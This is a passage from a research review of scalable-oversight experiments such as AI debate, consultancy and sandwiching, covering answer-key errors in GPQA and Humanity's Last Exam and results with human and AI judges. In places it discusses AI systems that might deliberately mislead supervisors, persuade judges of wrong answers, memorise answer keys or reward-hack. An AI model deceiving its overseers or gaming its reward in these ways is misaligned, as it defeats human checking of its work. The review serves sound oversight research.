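They applied this to nine benchmarks, not including GPQA, and had reviewers inspect the 50 most suspect questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real faults. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier careful revision had missed. Some faults were in the grading software, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Debate experiments avoid that problem because the judge only chooses between two answers.

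Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, take the idea further and include GPQA. They collected answers from 114 AI models on almost 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of answering a particular question correctly:

chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

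Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number *a* controls how steeply the curve rises. The number *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, usually by guessing, and *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it.

For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second curve, which falls as ability rises, fits better. Suppose the weakest models match the key 30% of the time and the strongest only 5% of the time. A question that is merely too hard should leave the strong models guessing as well, so something is drawing them to a different answer.

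The method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had wrong keys. These rates are based on GPT-5.4's judgments after it read other models' arguments for and against each key. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but strong models, including GPT-5.4, could still make the same mistake.

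Land and Bikel analysed 165 Diamond questions, of which six, or just under 4%, were flagged. They did not ask GPT-5.4 to settle these six because they thought GPQA was too difficult to judge without specialist knowledge. Instead, they assumed that every GPQA key was correct, so their appendix calls the six "false positives". Because the label rests on this assumption, it is not evidence that the six keys are right.

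One of the six questions is about the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The key gives about 12.6, while most of the models that disagree give about 3.9. An astronomer could probably settle this by redoing the calculation. Another question is about what a drug researcher should do before simulating how an invented molecule called Xantheraquin binds to its target. The key's answer is to combine computer predictions with early laboratory tests, and the leading alternative is to analyse all forms of the molecule but prioritise the most likely ones. Two competent pharmacologists might never agree on which is right.

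Land and Bikel suggest that the key may be right and the strong models wrong, because weak models answer more or less at random while stronger ones are just capable enough to be misled by a plausible wrong option. GPQA's writers designed their wrong options to have this effect on non-experts. A wrong key could produce the same pattern of answers, so the flagged questions might be among the worst in the set for an oversight experiment. But if their keys are right, they might be among the best, because a judge badly needs help when capable models confidently agree on a wrong answer.

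The method also misses wrong keys that strong models have learned to match, so the true share of wrong keys could be higher than the flagged share. An expert in each field could answer the six questions blind in an afternoon, along with the seven that Recchia and colleagues set aside.

### How Humanity's Last Exam fared

Experts have examined Humanity's Last Exam much more thoroughly than GPQA, and they found far more errors. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, concluded that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's news report on the audit, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, says that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check every answer fully. GPQA's validators, by contrast,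 answered each question themselves.

The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives a lower estimate: experts disagree with 15.4% of the answer keys in the public set. This is based on two audits of 200 questions each, with fixes in between. When experts disagreed with a key, the question's writer had a chance to reply. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

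*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The 73% of questions that were corrected or left uncertain did not all have faulty answers, because many corrections changed only the accompanying explanation, which does not affect a model's score.

Their test results give a better idea of how many corrections affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer, and by ten points on all text-only questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of all text-only questions. The same calculation for the six other models in their results gives between 24% and 29%.

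Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about a technique in which a fast AI model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each word. The test-taker has to say how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The answer in the original key was less than always, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, though an engineer who has measured the acceptance rate might defend the original.

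They also used AI models to look for errors and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. Some of the rise in scores could therefore come from changes that moved the key towards the answers models tend to produce. Even so, two teams and the benchmark's makers all found error rates well above any yet found in the Diamond set. An experimenter who wants to test human judges on newer and harder questions than GPQA's would have to accept a much less reliable key or pay to repair it.

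### How wrong keys and chance affect a debate experiment

Suppose a share *e* of GPQA's keys is wrong, each question has exactly one true answer among its four options, and an experimenter running two-option debates pairs the keyed answer with one of the others at random. A judge who chooses the true answer with probability *a* whenever it is available could face three situations:

| Situation | Share of questions | Chance that the key marks her right |
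|---|---|---|
| The keyed answer is true | 1 − *e* | *a* |
| The keyed answer is false and the other is true | *e*/3 | 1 − *a* |
| Both answers are false | 2*e*/3 | 1/2 |

The last row assumes that she is equally likely to choose either false answer. Multiplying across and adding up gives her measured score:

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − 4*e*/3) + 2*e*/3

The second term is the same for every protocol, so subtracting one protocol's score from another's removes it. The measured difference is therefore the real difference multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, which is 0.87 if a tenth of the keys are wrong. If judges are really right 80% of the time with debate and 70% with consultancy, they score 76% and 67.3%, a difference of 8.7 points instead of 10.

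| Share of wrong keys | A real ten-point difference measures | A perfect judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, as in the recheck by Recchia and colleagues | 9.5 points | 97.7% |
| 10% | 8.7 points | 93.3% |
| 26%, the most Rein allows for the unfiltered set | 6.5 points | 82.7% |

The shrinkage depends on how the experimenter picks the second answer. If a wrong key is always paired with the true answer, as in the earlier calculation, the factor is 1 − 2*e*, or 0.8 when a tenth of the keys are wrong. Keeping the most tempting option marked wrong, rather than a random one, would move the factor toward this value, since an option that tempts experts may well be true. If a faulty question has no true answer among its options, the factor is 1 − *e*, or 0.9. None of these cases would hide a large difference between protocols.

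The assumption that wrong keys affect every protocol equally is more worrying, because the errors could favour one protocol over another instead of only shrinking the difference between them. Suppose the AI systems have learned a misconception from the same textbooks as the question's writer. In a debate, the system defending the keyed answer would argue more confidently and with better material than its opponent, and the judge would score a point for accepting a false answer. A protocol that is better at passing on what the systems have learned would gain most from such errors.

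The same factor, 1 − 4*e*/3, applies to the expert gap, provided that people who miss the true answer choose evenly among the false ones. Wrong keys make the gap look smaller than it is, because experts lose more marks to them than non-experts do. If a tenth of GPQA's unfiltered keys are wrong, the real gap is 36 points instead of the published 31. At Rein's upper limit of 26%, it is 47 points, with experts at 86% and non-experts at 39%.

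Wrong answer keys don't change the share of the gap that a protocol closes if all the scores come from the same two-option questions. The share is one difference in accuracy divided by another, and wrong keys shrink both differences by the same factor.

For experiments of this size, chance is usually a bigger problem than the key. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is approximately:

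1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a judge who is right on 60% of the 198 Diamond questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The margin is wider for a difference between two protocols. Suppose different judges face different questions, with 198 verdicts under each protocol, and the true accuracies are 80% and 70%. The difference is ten points and its margin is about 8.5, so the experiment would probably detect the difference, though not reliably. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, the expected difference falls to 8.7 points and the margin rises to 8.8. Recovering the lost precision would take about 45% more questions, but the Diamond set has only 198.

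Repeating the test only partly reduces the uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs models on the Diamond set repeatedly and still reports standard errors of 2 to 3 points, or margins of error of roughly 4 to 6 points. More runs average out the luck in a model's answers, but another set of 198 questions might have suited the model better or worse. Likewise, ten biologists judging the same 20 debates provide less information than 200 separate debates would. Using the same questions under both protocols helps, because a question that happens to be easy then raises both scores.

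### What a score of 96% shows

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. On Vals AI's retired leaderboard, 26 models score above 90%. Its leader missed the equivalent of nine questions, and the next nine models are within about two points of it. The margin of error at this level is nearly three points, so the ranking of the top ten is very weak evidence of which model knows more science.

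Models can match a key without knowing the correct answer, so their matches do not establish that at least 96% of the keys are right.

A model may have seen the questions, because GPQA has been public since 2023 and parts of it appear in papers and web pages. Land and Bikel print the keyed answers to all six of their suspect questions in an appendix, so a future model trained on that paper could learn to match them whether or not they are right. Other tests have the same problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), an automatic audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, detected online copies of 47% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

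A model may also have learned to predict question writers' mistakes, which Rein expected to happen as scores passed the ceiling. Many mistakes are systematic, such as a common misconception or an obvious misprint, and a model that has read thousands of exam questions can often predict the answer the writer intended. Rein considers this a useful skill, but it's different from knowing chemistry, and it would lead the model to defend wrong answers in a debate.

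Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own independent runs and found no significant differences. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth came from an outside evaluator whose result the developer, Mistral, had endorsed. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch AI. This is good evidence that developers were not inflating their scores through the way they ran the test. It doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answer key would score equally well in both sets of runs.

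Wrong keys could help detect memorisation, because a model that knows the subject should reject them. On benchmarks of people's preferences between answers, Land and Bikel found that the model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that it trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they can't tell which. Nobody can run this test properly on GPQA until experts establish which of its keys are wrong.

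Most of the evidence on the Diamond set, however, suggests an error rate of a few per cent. The best models disagree with the answer key on about 4% of questions, Recchia and colleagues set aside 3.5%, and Land and Bikel flagged just under 4%. These figures are not fully independent, since two of them come from strong models' answers, and each method could miss wrong keys that look plausible. A few per cent is still more likely than the 26% at the bottom of Rein's range. Errors at that rate would reduce a ten-point difference between protocols by about half a point, which is a poor reason to dismiss an experiment that used the Diamond set.

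### When the system outscores the experts

Sandwiching places the AI system's ability between the non-expert's and the expert's, but the best systems now score higher than the expert on the Diamond set. Suppose a chemist is right 70% of the time, a system is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When only one of them is right, the odds are about ten to one that it is the system. A chemist who overrules the system after 15 minutes' work therefore usually makes the result worse.

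The experiment therefore loses its top layer, at least if that layer is a single expert who checks the biologist's final answer. It still has the answer key, which is more reliable than one chemist working alone because a writer took time to prepare it and two validators then tested it. The key can be used to mark the biologist's answer however well AI systems do on the same questions. She also knows no more chemistry than she did in 2023, so she still needs help, and a stronger system should be able to give her better arguments.

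The other losses depend on the protocol. In debate and ordinary consultancy, the experimenter assigns the answers, so a system can defend a wrong answer to any of the 198 questions. In open consultancy, the system chooses its own answer, and GPT-6 Astra would disagree with the key on only about seven questions. That is far too few to measure how often a biologist catches the system's mistakes. The key is probably wrong on some of the seven, and on those the biologist would lose a mark for correctly believing the system.

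Researchers who want to test judges on honest mistakes can use an older model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 59% on Vals AI's leaderboard, which leaves about 80 wrong answers for judges to catch. Its score also falls between those of GPQA's non-experts and OpenAI's doctoral recruits, as sandwiching requires. However, a biologist may find its mistakes easier to spot than those of current models.

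## Results with AI models as judges

Much of the evidence on whether debate helps with expert-level questions comes from experiments that use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a human non-expert. If a large accuracy gap between human experts and non-experts identifies questions that are too hard for a judge to answer unaided, a weak model should struggle with GPQA on its own and do better after hearing stronger models debate the answers. If difficulty instead depends on the pairing of system and judge, GPQA's 31-point human gap will be a poor guide to whether debate helps a particular model.

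Kenton and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, ran an early test using about five million calls to language models. They drew 128 questions from each of nine question sets and reduced every question to two options, the answer marked correct and a random wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small model that anyone can download.

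Each debate had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For each turn, the debater wrote four drafts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judge saw the finished arguments but not the debaters' private reasoning, then gave its answer without explaining it. In consultancy, the judge asked the consultant questions between rounds. Each question had two consultancy runs, one with the consultant assigned the right answer and one with the wrong answer.

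The nine sets fall into three types:

- Three are hidden-passage tasks: the QuALITY stories, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ (which come with Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA.
- Five have no hidden text: plain GPQA, the school maths of GSM8K, the common misconceptions of TruthfulQA, the school and college exam questions of MMLU, and the artificial logic puzzles of PrOntoQA.
- One, MMMU, has college-level questions with pictures. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge these, because the other judges could not read images.

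### GPQA with and without a hidden explanation

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA twice to compare a hidden-passage task with an ordinary one on the same material. In the plain version, the debaters and the judge see the question and two answers. In the extractive version, the debaters also see an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer and support their arguments with verified quotations from it, as in the debates over stories.

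For the ring-closure question, the explanation might say that four double bonds take part, so the methyl groups end up on opposite faces. A debater who has this explanation can quote it to the judge, but otherwise has to know the rule.

Both versions use the same questions, so the accuracy gap between human experts and non-experts is the same in both. If debate helps only in the extractive version, the benefit comes from something the explanation adds, and a large accuracy gap alone is not enough to produce it.

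The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of hidden information, because the explanation also gives the debaters knowledge they may not have had. Kenton and colleagues say that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler. It also supports only one side, whereas a science fiction story usually contains lines that either debater can use. A debater assigned "same face" would have to find support in a text written to show that "opposite faces" is correct. A cleaner test would add debaters that can answer the questions without the explanation, as current models usually can.

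GPQA's results appear only in appendix charts, and the reported p-values pool all the tasks of a type. Plain GPQA supplied 128 of the 640 questions without hidden text, so if debate raised accuracy by ten points on GPQA and did nothing elsewhere, the pooled gain would be only two points. The pooled results are evidence about GPQA only to the extent that it resembles the other four sets. With only 128 questions, an accuracy of 60% on GPQA would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The questions also came from the full GPQA dataset, whose answer key is less reliable than the Diamond set's.

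### Debate against consultancy and direct answering

Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-passage tasks and the tasks without hidden text. On the picture questions, Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but not in their appendix. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable to debate:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, hidden-passage tasks | Debate compared with direct answering, no hidden text |
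|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on the picture questions (p = 0.11). On the hidden-passage tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself.

The p-values come from randomly swapping the two protocols' results within each question 10,000 times and counting how often the resulting difference was as large as the real one. The result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because, if debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the four tests were independent, at least one test would give a p-value of 0.037 or less about 14% of the time.

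Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it was not a weak judge, and they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, which would explain Gemma 7B's failure. It also concludes that, without hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

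Debate could have beaten consultancy without improving on the judge's accuracy alone. Suppose a judge answers 75% of two-option questions correctly without help. Its accuracy would fall to 50% in consultancy if half the consultants argued for the wrong answer and it accepted every argument. In a debate, the judge gets an argument for each answer, and if the two are equally convincing, it can give the answer it would have given alone and score 75% again. Debate would then score 25 points higher than consultancy but no higher than the judge without help.

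AI judges seem to be easily led. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both judges became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct verdict and much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Weak consultants swayed the smaller judge as much as strong ones did, which suggests that it responded more to the presence of an argument than to its quality.

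Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve debate by varying the setup. They found no significant difference when they cut the debates from three rounds to one, showed the judge worked examples, or stopped selecting the most persuasive drafts. Asking judges to reason in writing before answering either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

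Debate may have done poorly partly because developers tune language models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues therefore suspect that a little training in judging could give debate an advantage over direct answering. Their judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position in the list, more so in debate than in the other protocols. Khan and colleagues found the same bias in AI judges, worst in GPT-3.5, but very little of it in people.

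### Letting the AI system choose its side

Fabien Roger designed open consultancy for AI systems that might deliberately mislead their supervisors. In his post, *Open consultancy*, the consultant is first trained to be as convincing as possible, a step that later experiments dropped. The developer then accepts the side the consultant picks as the answer, without asking the judge again. This works if the truth is easier to argue for, because a consultant rewarded only for convincing the judge would then do best by picking the truth, whatever its motives.

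Suppose a judge accepts the best argument for the right answer 70% of the time and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the judge is right in 70% of the cases where the consultant argues for the right answer and 40% of the cases where it argues for the wrong one, an average of 55%. In Roger's version, a consultant with access to these odds always picks the right answer, so even this small advantage for the right answer raises final accuracy on such questions to 100%.

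If the odds are reversed, the consultant always picks the wrong answer. The ring-closure question could easily be such a case, because the familiar textbook example favours the wrong answer. GPQA may contain more such cases than most question sets because its wrong options are tempting. Roger gave a 50% chance that a version of open consultancy in which the system reasons before picking a side would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on GPQA, and a 70% chance that open consultancy would win on QuALITY.

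One commenter on his post doubted that the truth has any advantage when the judge hears only one side. The commenter could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever one she heard. In a debate, she would have to compare them and reject one.

For their untrained version, Kenton and colleagues kept only those of their existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For the debate equivalent, which they called "open debate", they also reused old transcripts and marked the debater with the answer Gemini chose as the protagonist. Gemini's choice was right 84% of the time on tasks without hidden text.

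Judges sided with the system's preferred answer more often in open consultancy than in open debate. On tasks without hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. But when the system chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the error in open debate.

Invented figures show how two protocols can have the same accuracy and still differ in this way:

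| | Accepts a right choice | Rejects a wrong choice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 5% | 81% |
| Open debate | 88% | 45% | 81% |
| Always trusting the system | 100% | 0% | 84% |

The overall figures are based on the assumption that the system is right 84% of the time. The open-debate judge catches nine times as many mistakes as the open-consultancy judge, but it also rejects more right answers. Kenton and colleagues think catching mistakes is perhaps more important for training than accepting right answers, because a judge that approves the system's errors rewards it for repeating them.

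Simply trusting the system gives the highest accuracy in this example. Roger raised a similar point in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post about their paper. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a system believes, so he was not surprised that it fails to catch honest mistakes. Kenton and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure the feedback a system would receive in training, which depends on the judge's verdicts. Roger's comments also led them to look for bugs, and in July 2024 they published revised charts in which judges were more accurate in open consultancy than first reported.

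Neither side has established what a consultant would learn if it were rewarded for convincing the judge. Roger would like an experiment that trains a consultant this way and checks whether it starts arguing for answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to defend. GPQA would be a hard test of this.

### When the debaters do not know the answer

In an appendix to their study of debates over stories, Khan and colleagues describe earlier trials in which no text was hidden from the judge. In one set, GPT-4 served as both debaters and the judge on ten question sets. Debate gave lower accuracy than GPT-4 alone on every question set except TruthfulQA. They also paired GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, and again saw no improvement. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and that a judge that sees the whole question can ignore the debate and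 rely on its own knowledge.

Their debaters also had trouble defending wrong answers. On sets such as MMLU, a model assigned one would often concede or point out the error in its own argument. Khan and colleagues blame the training that makes chatbots honest, and Kenton and colleagues say their debaters may have had the same handicap. Concessions by dishonest debaters gave debate an unfair advantage by making the judge's task easier, but it still failed to beat direct answering in these trials.

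GPT-4 could answer more than 70% of the questions in each of the ten sets without help, which left little room for improvement. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%. They report no accuracy figures for the GPQA debates, only their impression that the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively and so did not help the judge.

The earlier correction for guessing may explain this result. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions can answer only about a fifth of them without guessing. On the other four-fifths, the debater assigned the right answer would have been no better able than its opponent to explain why that answer was right. GPQA was hard for the judge, as its human scores would suggest, but it was also too hard for the debaters. The human scores could not have shown this, because experts supply the knowledge in the human comparison, while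 the AI systems have to supply it in a debate.

Khan and colleagues recommended trying GPQA again with the next generation of models. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) includes a debate tournament on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set, but its purpose is to rank models by how often they win. Five freely available models debated each other. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, was also the judge, and it won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each of the other four. The ranking was consistent, with no case of one model beating a second that beat a third that beat the first.

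The published win rates for GPQA measure how often each model persuaded the judge, not how often the judge picked the right answer. They may even be a bad sign for oversight. If each model defended the right answer in half of its debates, a perfect judge would give every model a 50% win rate. Llama 4 Scout's 87% against its weakest opponent would then mean that it won at least 74% of the debates in which it defended a wrong answer. Favouritism could explain some of those wins, because language models tend to prefer their own writing. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than expected.

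Other recent experiments with AI judges have used different questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or unreliably marked.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained on an AI judge's verdicts, with the judge deliberately weakened in some runs. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training when an opponent replied to the first speaker, and more reliable still when the first speaker could then respond. Models trained with the weakened judge and this extra turn were nearly as accurate as models trained with the normal judge and only the opponent's reply.

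This result is more encouraging than those from models with no training in debate. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made no difference, and in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, GPT-3.5 became a worse judge after the second round. Training may teach debaters to use the extra turns well, as Kenton and colleagues had suggested it could. A weakened judge may also gain more from a long debate if it can still follow the argument.

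### The AI judge's own score

A question that is hard for a biologist may be easy for a weak AI model. The biologist has to search for the rule about double bonds, while the model may have seen it many times in training. A model can also fail on questions that need no expertise. PrOntoQA's puzzles, for example, state a few facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and ask whether a conclusion follows. They take patience but no specialist knowledge, so a chemist should have little advantage over a biologist. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about these puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, gave the wrong verdict. They traced 11 of those verdicts to errors in the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't take this into account.

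The same correction for guessing gives a rough idea of where different judges would start on two-option GPQA questions:

| Who answers | Four options | Estimated accuracy, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-4, when GPQA came out | 39% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 73% |
| Domain experts | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |

These figures are approximate because the people answered the unfiltered questions, the two newer models answered the Diamond set, and both people and models can have partial knowledge instead of either knowing an answer or guessing. The differences are still large enough to matter. GPT-4 would have started at about the same level as the human non-experts, so in 2023 the human figure was a fair substitute for GPT-4's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would start 17 points higher, close to the experts.

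An experimenter could now pair Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge with GPT-5 as debater. If the judge scored 80% after debates, comparing that with the human non-experts' 56% would suggest a gain of 24 points, but the judge would have gained only seven over its own 73% without debate. Another model might start below 56%, in which case comparing it with the human score would understate its gain. An experiment with an AI judge therefore has to report how both the judge and the debater score when they answer the same two-option questions directly.

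Even that score can mislead if the judge memorised the answers in training, because debate cannot improve an answer the judge already has. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate did not correct the weaker models' judgements even in experiments designed to control for prior exposure to the answers.

Testing an AI judge on each question is much cheaper than paying more people to attempt it. The judge can answer each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 50 times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of 9,900 short answers. Researchers could then separate the questions the judge reliably gets right from those it gets wrong or guesses, and check whether debate helps on the second group. Comparing that group with the questions GPQA's non-experts missed would show how well difficulty for humans predicts difficulty for the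 model.

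## Results with human judges who lack the expertise

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test Cotra's sandwiching proposal, in 2022. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and let them question one of Anthropic's early chat models. Five worked on MMLU, whose exam questions range from high-school to professional level. The other five answered questions about stories from QuALITY, with five minutes per question, too little time to read a whole story.

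Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone, without web access. In each group, one person did far better alone than the rest (on MMLU, 84% compared with an average of 57%). Bowman and colleagues excluded both people from the results because a participant who outperforms the model does not count as the non-expert that sandwiching requires.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
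|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score. They closed 55% of the gap to the expert score on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But the MMLU expert score of 90% is an earlier guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY expert score of 93.5% comes from people who had time to read the stories.

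The participants described methods that sound like real checking. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, to avoid getting "primed into believing false answers". Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself. They also learned the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in real oversight, so they could see which methods worked. This feedback seems to have taught them little, because their accuracy rose by less than one point between the first and second halves of the work.

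The participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers into a weighted vote, the answers with the maximum confidence, 99%, were right 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

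In a hypothetical example, a biologist takes 100 four-option questions. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer.

| | Her 40 known questions | The other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Biologist, copying the model when she doesn't know | 40 | 36 | 76 |

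She beats the model by 16 points without having checked a single one of its answers.

The same calculation works with Bowman and colleagues' figures. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers, after correcting for guesses. If they answered the rest by copying a model that is right on 57.2% of them, they would score 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out the tendency of people and models to find the same questions hard. Even so, copying could account for the whole gain.

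On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues read this as a sign that the right answers did not come from long cross-examinations. The evidence is weak, because people would also ask more about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong whatever their approach.

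On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference, and copying explains less of the gain. The calculation predicts 72%, about five points below the actual score. Participants could check the model's claims by asking for a quotation and finding it in the story, although this is the same kind of retrieval that helped judges in the hidden-passage debates.

Copying becomes less useful as models improve. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, the biologist would score 97%, only two points higher, and could not notice the three remaining errors. If the model already knew everything she knows, she would not improve on its accuracy.

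A large expert gap makes a successful experiment much easier to interpret. By the same correction, GPQA's non-experts knew about 12% of the answers. A non-expert who answered the questions she knew and copied a model with 60% accuracy on the rest would beat the model by only about five points. A bigger improvement would be hard to explain by what she already knew.

### Overseeing a model that is right three times in four

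Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Recchia and colleagues describe these as questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate, although the participants talked to GPT-3.5, an older model. For each participant, the model's direct answer was right on three questions and wrong on one.

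The participants first guessed the answer. Half of them then saw the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone could question the model for as long as they liked but could not search the web. They knew that the model was usually right.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a large gain over direct answering, the usual baseline. But a participant who accepted the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%, and the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Deferring to the model is therefore a much harder baseline to beat, and Recchia and colleagues think every oversight protocol should have to beat it. A £6 bonus for good questioning methods made no detectable difference.

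Participants who saw both arguments scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. Participants who saw the arguments did not improve significantly more from first guess to final answer. The arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong, as open debate did for the AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Unlike the human participants, those AI judges also rejected more right answers. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

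Their counts also show how often people caught the model's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) reached the right answer. GPT-3.5 gave 20 of these participants the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were right because of luck, slips, prior knowledge or an outside source. The remaining 40, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, were cases in which the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together. These cases are the best evidence of oversight in the experiment. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

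The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For every question, they saw GPT-4's chosen answer and its explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. This setup is open consultancy with a search engine added. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

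Participants without the list scored 74% and those with it scored 73%, so neither group did better than it would have by agreeing every time. The list may not have helped because its suggestions were poor. Specialists who reviewed them thought only about 40% would help a non-expert.

Doing the research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones. This happened even among the 39 people who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements. If an AI system wrongly told the biologist that the ring-closure reaction puts both methyl groups on the same face, it might add that heat closes the ring, that orbital symmetry controls the outcome, and that her textbook has a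 similar example. She could look up these three statements, find them true, and become surer of the false one.

Explanations had a similar effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles with an AI system described to them as about 76% accurate. They became more accurate after seeing the system's answer, but then seeing its explanation only made them more confident.

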